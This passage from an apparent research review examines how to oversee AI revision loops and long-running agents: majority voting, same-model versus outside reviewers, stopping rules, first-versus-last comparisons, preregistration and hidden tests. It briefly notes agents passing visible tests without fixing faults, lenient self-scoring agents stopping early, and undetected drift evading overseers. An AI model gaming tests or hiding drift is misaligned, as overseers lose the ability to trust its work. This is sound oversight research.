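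To test averaging, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32, and compared groups of the same size. Doubling the group size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged.

Averaging over several attempts works better for answering questions than for taking actions. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot undo that and try again, so Hägele and colleagues call the method impractical for agents acting in the world. An agent could still draft several plans and compare them before it acts.

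A majority vote can make a consistent error worse. If each of nine independent runs has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

Agreement among wrong answers also depends on whether the model's reasoning mode is on. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this mode on and off in two Qwen3 models and drew eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which roughly offset the harm to voting. But when a reasoning model is wrong, agreement among its answers is more likely to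 mislead an overseer who treats it as a sign of correctness.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a much larger effect. One of GPT-OSS 20B's scores for checking altered mathematical solutions fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with voting. Voting probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If single answers are right 76% of the time on average, a majority vote among such answers should be right on at least half the items, so the single answers and the votes probably came from different settings.

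Using different models helps less than the number of models suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that erred on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote could still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

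*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The problem was less common in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which found only four genuine cases of the whole panel agreeing on a wrong answer across 198 science questions, and traced each to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared.

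Panels may also become less independent as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

### Reviewers from the same model

A reviewer that runs on the writer's model may share the writer's drift, but it can also review poorly for other reasons. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems and revise each solution that a reviewer rejected.

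| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |

The gain from self-review could be chance. Self-review made only three of the 52 right answers wrong, but that result makes it look safer than it was. The reviewer wrongly rejected 18 of the right answers, and the writer gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases. A writer that followed criticism more closely would probably have lost more right answers.

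The outside reviewer produced a significant gain, but its advantage over self-review was not significant. Using that reviewer took about 3,500 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per problem, compared with fewer than 700 for a first draft alone. The model could have used the same number of tokens to write five drafts and take a vote among their answers, but the experiment did not test this.

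In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Claude and a session of GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in overall performance, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, which makes them harder to verify.

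A different model's answer can also mislead a reviewer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B got 783 of 1,000 mathematics questions right alone. Reviewing its own answers made little difference, raising the score to 788, but after reviewing answers from Ministral-8B it got 743 right.

For agents that carry out whole research projects, how strictly the reviewer scores may matter more than who wrote the work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had agents score their own ideas, experiments and papers, and revise anything below a threshold. When the agents also scored one another's papers, every agent got its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code. A lenient agent that revises until its own score meets the threshold will therefore tend to stop early, even if it does not favour its own work.

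### Stopping when edits become small

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* proposes ending revision once edits stay below a small threshold for several rounds and, optionally, the word count is stable. As the bill example showed, this rule can detect that an answer has settled but not whether it is correct.

Jiang and colleagues show that a loop can settle on a draft that is still wrong. Among runs that failed despite exact feedback, the last three drafts were identical in 55% of those with word-count rules, 49% of those with rules about particular words, and 71% of those with combined rules. An edit-size rule would treat every run that ended this way as finished, even though the checker was still reporting violations.

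Repeated drafts are more useful as a warning. Among word-count runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. This is only an association, but an overseer could use it to decide when to bring in a different model or a person.

The size of a change in wording is also a poor guide to its value. *ATLAS* (2026) describes agents that translate compiled programs back into a form programmers can analyse. Five rounds of feedback from a checker raised the share of outputs that ran correctly from 56.9% to 94.5%, but the outputs' textual similarity to the reference versions rose only from 50.9% to 51.4%.

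### Comparing the last version with the first

A shift of 0.02 per round on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to miss between neighbouring drafts. If it does not level off, it reaches 0.2 after ten rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, an overseer needs about

number of runs = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the change / average shift)²

If the change has a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives 1,764 runs for a shift of 0.02 between neighbouring drafts and 18 for a shift of 0.2 between the first and last drafts. Random changes may also build up from round to round. If that makes the variance of the first-to-last change ten times as large, the overseer needs about 176 runs, still a tenth as many as for neighbouring drafts.

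The judge should compare the two versions in both orders, without knowing which was written first. It also needs the original evidence, because it can tell from the two versions alone that a claim has become weaker, but not whether the weaker claim is more accurate. It will also miss errors already in the first draft unless it checks both versions against that evidence.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) gives a good reason to keep the original. It tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, rather than an even loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so someone who checked only a few edits could miss the worst ones.

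Image editors have a similar problem. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that each edited image can look realistic while areas nobody asked to change gradually take on the texture the generator tends to produce. For several systems, an automatic measure of those areas even improved from one turn to the next. Comparing each image only with the previous one would hide the accumulated change.

### Keeping records and fixing the analysis in advance

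Saved drafts show when a claim missing from the last version disappeared. *PRECEPT* (2026), a system in which coding agents revise a library of security principles, records every accepted revision, so a reviewer can trace each principle to its source. It also requires each edit to name one target, and it applies an edit to existing text only if the target still contains the text to be replaced. These rules prevent agents from accidentally rewriting other passages, but a series of small, properly recorded edits could still shift the principles in one direction.

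For data analysis, the record should include the analyses the agent discarded. A reader who sees only one significant result cannot tell how many other analyses the agent tried.

Scientists limit this freedom by preregistering their analysis, which means committing to it before the data exist. When a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, this protection fails because a researcher can try the model first and preregister whatever worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to their prompts, settings and tests, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

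They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and in the second, which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. Of 23 false effects in the first task, 17 (73.9%) disappeared with the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the second. When Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared. Even when the researcher deliberately chose the most promising prompt, the protocol stopped at least 60% of false effects.

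Random variation could explain much of the diary result. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed on all 100 pairs would reach that threshold in about 31% of runs, so about 69% of the effects produced by guessing would disappear in a new run. Preregistration is meant to remove lucky results, but a bias that several models share can survive it. One prompt with worked examples produced results between 54% and 58% with four consecutive releases from two developers.

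The protocol did not make it noticeably harder to detect real effects that the researchers added to the diary data. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into AI systems that do research on their own. The protocol would help when such an agent uses a model to label data. If the agent instead has an ordinary dataset, changing the model does not undo earlier searches through the same numbers, so a confirmatory test would need new or held-back data. Clearer instructions also limit the agent's choices, as the cancer example showed, but they may not remove the effect of its prior beliefs.

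### Feedback from outside the loop

Tests and outside evidence can correct a drift that the model does not recognise. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. In one condition, the models revised without guidance for up to five turns. In the other, they learned after each turn which criteria they had missed.

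| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The main difficulty was identifying what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist but no advice on how to satisfy it, its pass rate reached 75.8%. When models received only half of the feedback, they fixed most of what it covered but still did poorly on the rest. Without guidance, they typically stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although most answers still failed.

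The guided scores are somewhat inflated because the same judge, GPT-4.1, used the same checklist for both the feedback and the final score. A model could satisfy every criterion while making the answer worse in ways the checklist did not cover. The tested models are more than a year old, so newer ones may find more of their own omissions.

Good feedback helps only if the model can use it. When Jiang and colleagues had two models revise the same drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 85.4% of cases and GLM in only 8.3%. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, whether the feedback was to cut 10 words or add 20. The strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded at least 98% of the time on every kind of rule, but rules about word counts are much simpler than a request to weigh conflicting evidence.

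Tests can provide equally specific feedback on code. In *SAFEdit* (2026), up to three attempts with test feedback raised average success on code-editing tasks from 51.2% to 68.6%. An overseer should keep some tests hidden, because the agent may learn to pass the visible ones without fixing the underlying fault.

### When safeguards suppress improvement

These gains are also drift, since the answers move in a consistent direction. A rule that penalised every change from the first draft would have prevented them, along with GPT-6 Astra's warranted corrections to overstated scientific claims. A better rule would target changes that depend on something irrelevant to the answer. An audit can isolate these by comparing revisions for users who hope for opposite answers.

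A good measure may stop working once developers train a model on it. A model that never changes its beliefs would ignore new evidence, yet it would pass both tests because it has a Martingale Score of zero and shows no pull toward what users hope for. The earlier attempt to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure had a similar side effect. Developers can reduce this risk by using some measures only for audits.

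Cost limits how often anyone can run such audits. Lee and colleagues paid about $0.04 per problem for automatic grading in the unguided condition. At that price, grading all 12,000 runs of the example audit would cost roughly $460. But if each run were a $100 project lasting several days, producing the work would cost $1.2 million. An overseer of such agents would have to settle for fewer runs and look only for large shifts.

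### Agents that work for days

Most of this evidence comes from much shorter work, such as single questions, short labelling tasks and loops of at most eight rounds. The evidence for keeping unlikely objections out of the writer's prompt also comes only from short business reports.

Two studies come closer to long-running work, but neither directly tests a safeguard. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* measured the damage after 20 interactions but did not test whether a comparison with the original would have led anyone to repair it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* covers complete research papers and uses three reviewers, but its case against a single reviewer rests on differences between the reviewers' scores. The case for applying edit-size rules, complete logs or blind comparisons of first and last versions to agents that work for days is therefore an inference from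 shorter tasks.

Averaging independent results reduces noise however long each run takes, and an original document remains useful for comparison after any number of edits. But a drift rate measured over the first few rounds may not hold over several days, because the agent accumulates notes, changes files it will later read, and takes actions it cannot undo.

Saved checkpoints could make longer tests more practical. An overseer could copy the agent's files and notes at the end of a day, start several copies from that point in an isolated environment, and compare their next day's work. Differences between the copies would indicate noise, while a change from the checkpoint that the copies share would suggest drift. Every copy would inherit any drift from before the checkpoint, so the overseer would still need to compare the results with the original task and the first version.
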